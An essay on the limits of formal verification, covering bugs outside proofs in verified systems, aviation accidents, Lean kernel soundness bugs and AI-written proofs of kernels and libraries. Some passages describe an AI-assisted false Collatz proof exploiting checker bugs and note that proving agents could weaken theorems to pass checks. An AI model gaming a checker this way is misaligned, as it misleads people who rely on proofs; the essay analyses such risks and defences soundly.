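Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the network or the operating system. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that does not prevent packets from being lost or duplicated. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

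One crash occurred in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function listed the log entries that a slow server had missed, and called itself once for each entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the lead server. The function's logic was correct, but its proof did not cover memory use, and neither does CompCert's theorem.

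The specification bug in IronFleet did not affect the program as written, because its code filtered out repeated requests. But when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. A client that sent "add 1", got no answer and tried again could then have increased a counter by 2. The developers already knew about this gap and did not consider it a bug, since their definition of correctness did not require each request to take effect only once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

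The build-tool bug was potentially worse. If the prover crashed, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because its developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree, and found none in the verified systems. Protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used or mature systems without proofs, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Even so, finding no protocol bugs in eight months is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. Csmith similarly found wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unproved front end but none in its proved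 optimisations.

The same thing happened in 2026 with a compression library verified in Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs on malformed files found no memory errors in the library's own code. The tester did find two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, and kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* explains how to trigger it. A 156-byte ZIP file can declare that its contents take up 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. When the runtime adds room for a 24-byte header, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reads the data into a 23-byte buffer with effectively no limit on the length. The bug is an integer overflow, like the one in next_command, and it was in code that every user of the library had to trust.

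### Kernel crashes in seL4 13.0.0

seL4 shows the difference between proved and unproved versions of the same program. Version 13.0.0, released on 1 July 2024, fixed a null-pointer error that could crash the whole system. According to seL4's revision history, the crash occurred when a program sent an interrupt to a virtual processor that had no thread attached. Only multicore Arm versions with virtual machines were vulnerable, and these have no proof. In the configurations that the proof of the C code covers, it rules out null-pointer errors.

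The same release fixed another crash, on 64-bit Arm without virtual machines, a configuration that also had no proof at the time. A program could cause the crash by requesting a certain kind of cache maintenance on a page that was not writable. The developers noted that this fault did not affect 32-bit Arm. Two years later they fixed the cache maintenance crash on 32-bit Arm described earlier, in a version whose C code did have a proof. The two faults had slightly different triggers, so the 2024 note may have been right. But the proof does not model caches, so the developers could not have learned from it that a similar problem remained.

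### Wrong requirements: Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, pitched down twice without a command from its pilots. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the accident to an algorithm in the flight control computers.

The A330 has three units that supply the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If one of these differed too much from the other readings, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, and if the difference lasted longer than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. That dealt with a single short spike, and with a lasting fault. But suppose the true angle is 2 degrees:

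1. Unit 1 jumps to 50 degrees. The computers hold the old value of 2.
2. The reading returns to 2 within a second, so the computers do not reject the unit.
3. The hold ends after 1.2 seconds. If unit 1 has jumped to 50 again at that moment, the computers use the average, 26 degrees.

An angle of attack of 26 degrees would mean a stall, so the computers push the nose down. On Flight 72 they commanded up to 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. The Bureau's final report, published in 2011, identified a limitation in the algorithm's design, not a coding mistake. The limitation had caused a pitch-down on only this flight in about 28 million hours flown by A330s and A340s.

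A proof that the code implemented the algorithm would therefore have succeeded, and so would a proof that the code had no run-time errors, since an average of 26 is a legal number. Proof could have helped earlier if someone had stated the requirement that one faulty unit must never cause a large elevator movement and tried to prove that the algorithm met it. The pattern of two spikes would then have appeared as a counterexample. But Airbus's unit proofs do not check the algorithm against high-level requirements, because Airbus writes those requirements in ordinary language.

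The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor's angle-of-attack reading was far too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its final report on the Lion Air crash (2019) that MCAS was vulnerable because its design relied on a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false activation, which the committee found consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. Ethiopia's investigators also attributed the second crash to repeated MCAS commands based on false sensor data.

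MCAS moved the stabiliser when Boeing had designed it to. A proof that it met its requirements would have confirmed this, and might have made people more confident in a dangerous design.

The MAX's display software did not meet its requirements. It was supposed to alert pilots on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the alert appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. The Lion Air aircraft didn't have the option, and the Indonesian committee listed the missing alert as a contributing factor. Formal verification could well have caught this error. However, the missing alert was not the main cause of the crash, and Boeing had found the error in 2017 without a proof.

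### Corrupted data on the A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 on autopilot pitched down near Florida and briefly lost altitude. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports 22 injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reports that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix.

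The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace every ELAC B L104 with an L103+, or modify it, before the next flight. The ELAC, or elevator aileron computer, moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order and kept the requirement, warns that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each.

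The cause is less certain than the remedy. EASA identifies a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. Clive Dyer, a space radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, disputes the role of the sun. He found that solar radiation had been normal that day and suspected a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, according to Asianet Newsable. Either kind of radiation could flip a bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1.

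Ordinary proofs about programs, like seL4's, assume that this doesn't happen. A correctness proof of L104 under this assumption would have said nothing about the danger, and would probably have treated L104 and L103+ as equally good. (Astrée's published successes on Airbus flight control software concern the A340 and A380, not this computer.)

But it would be a mistake to put this down to hardware alone. AeroInside quotes an Airbus message that describes the vulnerability as one of the ELAC B hardware "fitted with software L104", and the remedy included a software change. Software can protect against flipped bits, usually by detecting and correcting errors, according to avionics guidance quoted by SCSC (2026), the newsletter of a British club for safety engineers. For example, a program can store three copies of a value, a, b and c, and compute the majority of each bit:

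```c
r = (a & b) | (a & c) | (b & c);
```

If radiation changes any one copy, r remains correct. This is easy to prove if the model allows a copy to change. The coded processor on Line 14 takes a similar precaution by checking calculations while the train runs. Formal verification can therefore help with hardware faults too, but engineers have to decide which faults to include in the model.

### False proofs accepted by Lean

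On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. The proof was wrong because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean.) In Lean, one defines a data type by listing the ways to construct its members. A type can have a parameter that none of these constructors mentions. When such a type occurred inside the definition of another, the kernel translated it into a simpler internal form, and the unused parameter disappeared before the kernel had checked it. A proof could hide a nonsensical expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

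nanoda did check that expression, but had an unrelated bug that made it accept this particular one. Its developers had already fixed that bug, and Kumar's proof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

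Other faults emerged that summer. Lean's August release notes (Lean, 2026) list five soundness bugs, which could make Lean accept a false theorem. Two of them also affected the procedure Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An engineer would be unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug by accident, because the usual front end catches the bad expression unless someone writes a program that bypasses it. The bugs are therefore mainly dangerous when a proof's author is dishonest, or is a machine that will submit anything the checker accepts.

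Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that more checkers would help. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car that then breaks down as well. He prefers Isabelle's design, in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so there is no need to store the whole proof for a second checker. He also acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

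Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI model to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught every one the model found. These were deliberate attacks, not false proofs that somebody had relied on, so they don't quite contradict Paulson, but they do show that a second checker can reject proofs that the first wrongly accepts. The Collatz proof got past both checkers only because it exploited a separate bug in each.

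Lean's developers have since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, is itself written in Lean and has been proved to accept only what has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction. It is fast enough to check Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

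The consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent and that Lean's compiler and runtime work, but the ZIP file caused an overflow in that runtime. To reduce this risk, the developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers. The argument is still somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. A bug in the kernel could in principle have made it accept a false consistency proof, but the bug would also have to hide a real fault in con-leche.

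### Can a proof guarantee what a machine does?

The best-known objections to program proof are much older than these cases. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read its proof, use it and look for mistakes. They thought proofs of programs could not earn the same trust because they are so long and tedious that nobody would read them. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine, but cannot guarantee what happens when it runs on a physical computer, because we can only learn how a physical computer behaves by observing it.

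Defenders of verification accept much of Fetzer's argument. In 1969, Hoare had already made an exception for the reliability of the electronics. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that its proofs do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory, but adds that testing cannot rule this out either. More importantly, a proof comes with a list of assumptions, so engineers can concentrate on a few specific questions instead of examining thousands of lines of code.

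The A320 case supports Fetzer's claim about physical machines, but the distributed systems support the Foundation's reply. Fonseca and colleagues found all 16 bugs in components that the proofs assumed were correct, typically only a few hundred lines long. They then wrote tests for these components, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing a whole distributed system this effectively would be much harder.

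The reply is weaker if the list of assumptions is incomplete. Verdi's proof depended on there being enough stack memory, but nobody had listed that as a condition. Assumptions that are written down can also be false. seL4's developers had long stated that they assumed correct cache management, and they reviewed that code by hand, yet faults in it survived for years. Boeing's assumption about pilots was also known, and it was false. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and a proof can at most identify what that evidence must cover.

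De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people would not read the proofs, but this has been less of a problem than they expected because proof checkers spare anyone from reading, for example, the 200,000 lines behind seL4. Their argument for human scrutiny applies better to checkers and specifications. Bugs in Lean's kernel were exposed only when people attacked it, and it was outsiders reading IronFleet's specification who questioned whether its guarantees were strong enough. A false proof about an obscure device driver might not attract the scrutiny that a disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to receive, so the driver's users would have more reason to run several checkers.

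## Proofs written by AI models

People wrote most of the proofs in the earlier sections, and the two refinement proofs for seL4 alone took 11 person-years. In 2026, language models began to do most of the writing. In September, two researchers at MIT published a proof that covers a whole operating-system kernel down to its machine instructions. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work the company did in October with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

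### Why proof suits a language model

Language models state mistakes with confidence, so a person usually has to check their output. A program can check a proof, and it applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

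People don't have to read the proof, but they do have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and, if the theorem is about compiled code, the model of the machine. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google, mostly at Google DeepMind, used AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) to verify the reference implementation of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. Reviewers have to read the specifications and processor model that the proof depends on, which total about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof, and are still three times as long as the seL4 kernel.

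The properties include forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it as a proof of the approved specification. Without that rule, an agent could pass the check by proving an easier theorem instead.

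The bugs in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 show that Kleppmann slightly overstates the case when he calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. Running a second checker is an easy precaution.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A fuzz test runs a program on semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, does this for open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short function that passes a block of bytes to the library. In simplified form:

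```c
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

This function already implies a specification, because a parser shouldn't crash whatever bytes it receives. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian technology news site, the team converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then proved them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, which can be put as follows:

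*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

An invented example shows what the change from tests to proof involves. Suppose a library reads a 32-bit count n from the start of a file and reserves 24 × n bytes of memory for that many records. If n is 178,956,971, the product is 4,294,967,304, which is 8 more than 2³², so it wraps around to 8 in 32-bit arithmetic. The program reserves only 8 bytes, and the first record runs past the end of them. If the file contains just one record, only 23 of the 4.3 billion possible counts cause such an overrun, and a fuzzer that varies the whole file could easily miss them all.

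A proof has to show that every write stays inside the reserved memory. Here it would fail at the multiplication, because 24 × n bytes are enough only if the product doesn't wrap around. One repair is to reject any file whose count is larger than its size in bytes, since each record takes up at least one byte. In a file smaller than 64 MB, n is then at most about 67 million and 24 × n at most about 1.6 billion, which fits in 32 bits. This completes the proof, but only for files under 64 MB. The theorem would not apply to a 200 MB file, which could still contain the count that causes the overflow.

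### What Claude proved and what it found

The proofs cover 239 entry points in the 123 libraries and total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). According to OpenNET, they are written in Rocq, and a binary of 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines. That is roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction.

If a program crashes on some input, no valid proof can show that it never crashes, so a failed proof attempt can help find a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some were logic errors. Anthropic writes that bugs in these libraries had gone undetected for years.

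These findings are good evidence that the method adds something to fuzzing, because the libraries were already in Google's fuzzing project and the team started from the same tests. Anyone can confirm them without trusting the proofs, by running the faulty version on the input that breaks it.

The main innovation was arguably the choice of specification. For seL4, people wrote 4,900 lines to define what the kernel should do. Here the specification consisted of tests the library's developers had already written and a requirement not to crash, which is the same for every library. The team could therefore verify many programs without working out what each one is for.

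### Limits of the no-crash theorems

For the same reason, the theorems don't show that the libraries give correct results. A decompression library that turned every file into zeros could satisfy its no-crash theorem. Astrée's result for the Airbus flight control software has a similar limit, although Astrée analysed C source code and Claude's proofs are about compiled programs.

The team proved more in two cases. Claude showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also generated an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal definition of how Python behaves. To compare it with CPython, the most widely used Python interpreter, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results matched for 99.95 percent of the programs and differed for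 about 850. The proof could not have revealed these differences, because it checks the interpreter against the formal definition and not against CPython. OpenNET reports that they were known edge cases.

A no-crash theorem applies only to the code that its entry point calls. If the test uses a library's default settings, the theorem doesn't cover an application that changes them.

The proofs cover binaries for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. Most servers and phones have x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler generates different instructions, so the proofs don't cover the copies of these libraries that most people run. Fixes to the source code still help everyone. The theorems also don't cover errors from several threads running at once, hardware faults, or dynamic linking, which is how Linux programs usually load shared libraries when they start.

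*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof of the complete behaviour of a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program. The proof includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which is statically linked, so the program contains it instead of loading it. Zellic and V12 combined AI models with expert guidance, and they chose to verify machine code partly because that leaves no compiler to trust. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, so moving proofs from RISC-V to x86 is likely to take considerable work.

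### The xv6 kernel

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, somewhat fewer than seL4, but provides files, processes and a file system, which seL4 leaves to other programs. Its developers did not design it for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified it with AI agents in 102 days, including the time they needed to build the framework. (Zeldovich is also one of the 15 authors of Anthropic's report, so the two projects are not entirely independent.)

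Their main theorem is about what a person at the console can see. If the user types

```
echo hello world
```

then the only output the system may produce is "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors, such as running out of memory. The theorem also covers combinations of a few other commands, and files that have to survive a reboot. If the user saves a word to a file and the power is then cut and restored, a search of the file must still find the word.

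Almost everything in the kernel has to work for the theorem to be true. The kernel must start up, read the shell program from the disk, set up memory for it, switch between processes and handle interrupts, while up to eight processor cores run at once. The theorem starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and the disk image, so it doesn't depend on a compiler being correct. It uses the official RISC-V model for the processor, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, devices and power failures.

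The proof covers much of what seL4's developers had to assume, and lacks some of what they proved:

| | seL4 on 32-bit Arm | xv6 on RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Proved, except for assembly and boot code | Proved |
| Assembly and boot code | Assumed | Proved |
| Stale address translations | Assumed absent | Proved absent |
| Devices that write to memory | Assumed absent or correct | Proved, for modelled devices |
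| Several cores | No | Yes |
| One program cannot learn another's data | Proved | No |
| Kernel calls always finish | Proved | No |

The last row follows from the form of the theorem. The theorem specifies which outputs are legal but doesn't require any output, so a kernel that froze immediately after starting would satisfy it. This is the weakness of partial correctness described in the first section. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. That shows the kernel doesn't satisfy the theorem merely by producing no output, but not that every process will keep making progress.

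The missing confidentiality theorem would be more serious in a system shared by several users. The kernel theorem implies that one process can't corrupt another, but not that a process's data stays secret. seL4's developers also needed a separate proof of confidentiality.

If the user overwrites the shell program with rubbish, the theorem no longer covers the output, though the kernel's own data remain intact. The theorem also assumes a model of shared memory in which all writes go into a single order, though a core may see other cores' writes late and may read different addresses out of order. The RISC-V standard allows processors to reorder memory accesses more freely, so the theorem applies only to chips that stay within the model.

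### What the people did on xv6

The agents wrote the proofs and some of the intermediate specifications. The result is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 lines of proof for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for the original proof of seL4. Part of the difference must come from the hardware detail and concurrency in the xv6 proof.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof and devised its framework, which extends a method called concurrent separation logic to hardware. A direct proof would have to consider every order in which the cores and devices can act. With separation logic, each part of the proof tracks what a core currently owns, such as its registers or the data protected by a lock it holds. Because no other core can change those data in the meantime, the proof can step through the code as if that core were running alone. The framework then has to guarantee, once,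 that results obtained this way hold for the whole machine.

They were also heavily involved in designing the layers between the machine code and the final theorem, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The work revealed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also revealed bugs in the official RISC-V model and in the tool that translates this model into Lean. The model bug is more instructive because the proof assumes that the model is correct. Proof work can sometimes expose a false assumption that makes the code impossible to prove correct, but an error that made the proof easier could go unnoticed.

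If both authors had worked on nothing else for the 102 days, the total would be less than seven person-months. That is a small fraction of the time seL4 took, though the proofs are not equivalent. The authors also had advantages that seL4's developers lacked in 2005, including an existing processor model and Iris, a mature framework for separation logic. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the AI's contribution from that of the better tools, but two people probably could not have written 1.6 million lines of proof by hand in 102 days.

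### Models tested on seL4's lemmas

Two studies from early 2026 measured how many theorems from the seL4 project small language models could prove when given the theorem statements without the original proofs.

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that a company could run on its own computers, since confidential projects often can't send code to an outside service. They took an open model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained it on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs. Each step came with an explanation of why it applies and how it changes what remains to be proved. They excluded all steps of the test theorems from the training data.

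AutoReal receives a theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, and writes a complete proof in one go. Isabelle then checks the proof, and any use of "sorry" counts as a failure. AutoReal proved 341 of 660 important seL4 theorems (51.67 percent). The best earlier result was 27.06 percent with GPT-4, but on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than it looks. AutoReal also proved 53.88 percent of 451 theorems from three other projects on security and cryptography.

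He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, had the model interact with Isabelle at every step instead. Their system searches a tree of possible proofs:

1. A fine-tuned model looks at what remains to be proved and suggests several next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each of them. If it rejects a step, a program attempts a repair, for example by keeping the lemmas that the model chose and combining them with a different proof command.
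3. Other tools look for counterexamples to the remaining goals. If there is one, that branch can't lead to a proof, and the system drops it.
4. The system continues from the most promising state. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own automatic prover, tries to finish the proof.

This system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in its seL4 test. An earlier model trained on seL4 proofs had proved 88 of 1,077. The search works well even with a weak model, because the model needs to be right only some of the time and a wrong guess does little harm.

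The success rate of 77.6 percent counts short proofs, which are easy to find, the same as long ones, so it doesn't measure how much of the work the system did. In an earlier benchmark, nearly 40 percent of the theorems had one-line proofs. He and colleagues also tested people working with the system, and report that the collaboration reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1 percent on average. That figure is more useful to a company, although it doesn't include the effort of writing specifications.

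### Why a known lemma is easier than a new proof

He and colleagues discuss a lemma about swapping two capabilities between slots in the kernel. It states that if the kernel has no dangling pointers (references to objects that don't exist) before the swap, it has none afterwards, provided each capability is valid in its new slot. The original proof has only three steps.

Most of the difficulty came before those three steps, in realising that the proof of the kernel would need this lemma and finding the condition that makes it true. Without the condition, the proof would have failed, and someone would have had to work out whether the lemma, the invariant or the kernel was wrong. A model that receives the finished lemma is given a statement already known to be true and provable, along with the earlier lemmas it can use. Much of the work on seL4 went into finding and proving invariants, and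 a test on existing lemmas starts from the results of that search.

Even so, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, leading general models of late 2025, failed to prove the lemma. They recognised the setting but misused a proof command specific to seL4 and cited lemmas that don't exist, and Isabelle's error messages did not help them enough to fix these mistakes. He and colleagues gave them about a minute of reasoning and a few repair attempts, much less than the agents on xv6 had. Models have also improved a great deal since, so the failure is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

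Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole formalisation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar role on xv6, though the agents there handled far larger pieces of the work.

Some projects have failed at this larger task. *Building an Unverified Compiler with Agents* (Basis, 2026) describes an attempt at a verified compiler that remained unverified because its proofs had gaps. Compilers are hard to verify. CompCert's proof, for example, needs a relation between program states for each pass, and a relation that works for 30 kinds of instruction may fail on the next. Fixing it can mean repairing everything that depends on it. An agent can therefore write many correct lemmas without ever proving the theorem they were meant to support. The proof assistant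 makes such a failure visible because it lists what is still unproved.

### The remaining bottleneck

After an AI model finishes a proof, someone still has to check whether it proved the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easy to produce. They work for Runtime Verification, which does verification for clients and so has an interest in this argument, but they support it with results from several benchmarks.

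A formal model written by an AI may not match the program it describes. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how etcd, a database that runs on several servers, uses the Raft protocol to keep its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. In another case, the model stored votes as a set, while the program used a table with one entry per voter. If a server voted for A and then for B, the program would keep only the vote for B, but the model would keep both. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

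Proofs about machine code avoid this problem because they apply to the binary itself. The model of the processor can still be wrong, but many proofs use the same model, so people have more chances to find its errors.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, try to reduce the risk by testing. Their agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Before starting on a proof, they compare each copy's results with CPython's own for tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviews the work. One function computes how many numbers are in a range that starts at lo, stops before hi and goes up by step:

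1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

For a range from 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy also wraps around, as the C version does, when a number gets too large for 64 bits. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16 percent of CPython. The work had produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory. But only tests check that the copies match the C code, so a copy that was wrong on one rare input could pass.

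A theorem can also be true without meaning what people intended. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of how well models translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translation made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. A statement with an impossible condition is true whatever its conclusion, so Lean would accept a proof of the translated claim.

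The same can happen to a program's contract. If next_command had the precondition that lo ≤ hi and hi < lo, any postcondition would be provable, and the proof would be useless to callers. A reader would notice this contradiction, but in a specification of several thousand lines, a contradiction might be spread over a dozen definitions.

AI models can get specifications wrong. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its statements, 89.5 percent compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. In another, on Verus, specifications written by language models left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. The first study is about mathematics, so its rate may not carry over to software, but it shows that compiling is a poor test of whether a statement is faithful to the original.

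An honest and correct specification can also be too weak. The compression library in Lean from the previous section has a theorem that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me quotes the theorem, which in simplified form is:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. Proving that other programs can read the compressed file, or what decompress does with a damaged one, requires separate theorems. The zlib proof in Anthropic's project is stronger in this respect because it compares the code with the published standard.

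Much software has no such standard to compare with. Python has a manual, but as Andrews and Zhang point out, it barely covers unusual cases, and in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether memory can run out, and which operations other threads may interrupt. These are choices about what the program is for, which proof search cannot make.

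Bug-finding depends much less on a good specification. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Anthropic's coding agent, asked a Claude model to formalise one of the company's own software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. A mistaken formal model of the program can produce false alarms, but engineers can check each reported bug against the real code. They have no comparable way to check a claim that no bugs remain. Keles is optimistic about the field and believes that AI has made formal verification mainstream. Yet he writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that hearing that a system is formally verified still doesn't give him much confidence that it is correct, partly because people mean such different things by the term.

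Language models could in principle review specifications as well as write them, but those used as judges in the Verus study missed a quarter of the faulty ones. An agent whose goal is to finish a proof also has an incentive to weaken the statement when it meets a bug, and the proof checker would accept a valid proof of the weaker statement. In AlphaProof Code, people approve the specification first and the agents proving it can't change it, which guards against this as long as those people read it carefully.

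## Which software under an AI system can be proved correct

Making proofs easier to produce helps only where somebody can write down what the software should do, and how feasible that is varies greatly between the layers of an AI service. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's notes to a language model in a data centre and asks for a summary. The request crosses the internet in encrypted form and reaches a virtual machine, which a hypervisor separates from those of other customers. The operating system passes the request to the serving program, which runs the model. A compiler has already turned the model's calculations into instructions for an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU), and the GPU's built-in software, or firmware, controls the chip. The summary also depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training.

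| Layer | Usable specification? | Proved by the end of 2026 | What a full proof would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network encryption | Yes, in published standards | Many cryptographic routines, parts of the protocol code | Leaks and forgeries due to coding errors |
| Hypervisor | Yes | The core of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine | One customer reading another's memory |
| Operating system | Only for small kernels | seL4 and xv6, but not Linux | A program taking over the kernel |
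| Serving program | For privacy, yes | Research programs that run small models | Mixing up or keeping customers' data |
| Accelerator compiler | Partly, because of rounding | Compilers for small research languages | Wrong results from a correct model definition |
| Firmware | Yes, for security functions | Some of NVIDIA's | Buffer overflows, loading of unauthorised code |
| Weights | Not for open-ended answers | Narrow properties, mostly of small networks | Only violations of those properties |

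### From the network to the operating system

Web traffic uses a protocol called TLS. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft, Inria and elsewhere began Project Everest, which aimed to verify all the software behind secure web connections. Its cryptographic code, HACL*, is now widely used. Amazon and Galois have also proved parts of Amazon's TLS library correct, but most servers still run protocol code without a complete proof.

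A proof of memory safety would have ruled out Heartbleed, a bug found in the OpenSSL library in 2014. A client could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the contents of adjacent server memory, sometimes including secret keys. But TLS encryption ends at the provider's server, so the provider could store the patient's notes without contradicting any theorem about TLS.

Some AI safety researchers care about these protocols because they regard the model itself as a possible attacker. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes one whose "survival plan routes through SSH a lot". (SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer.)

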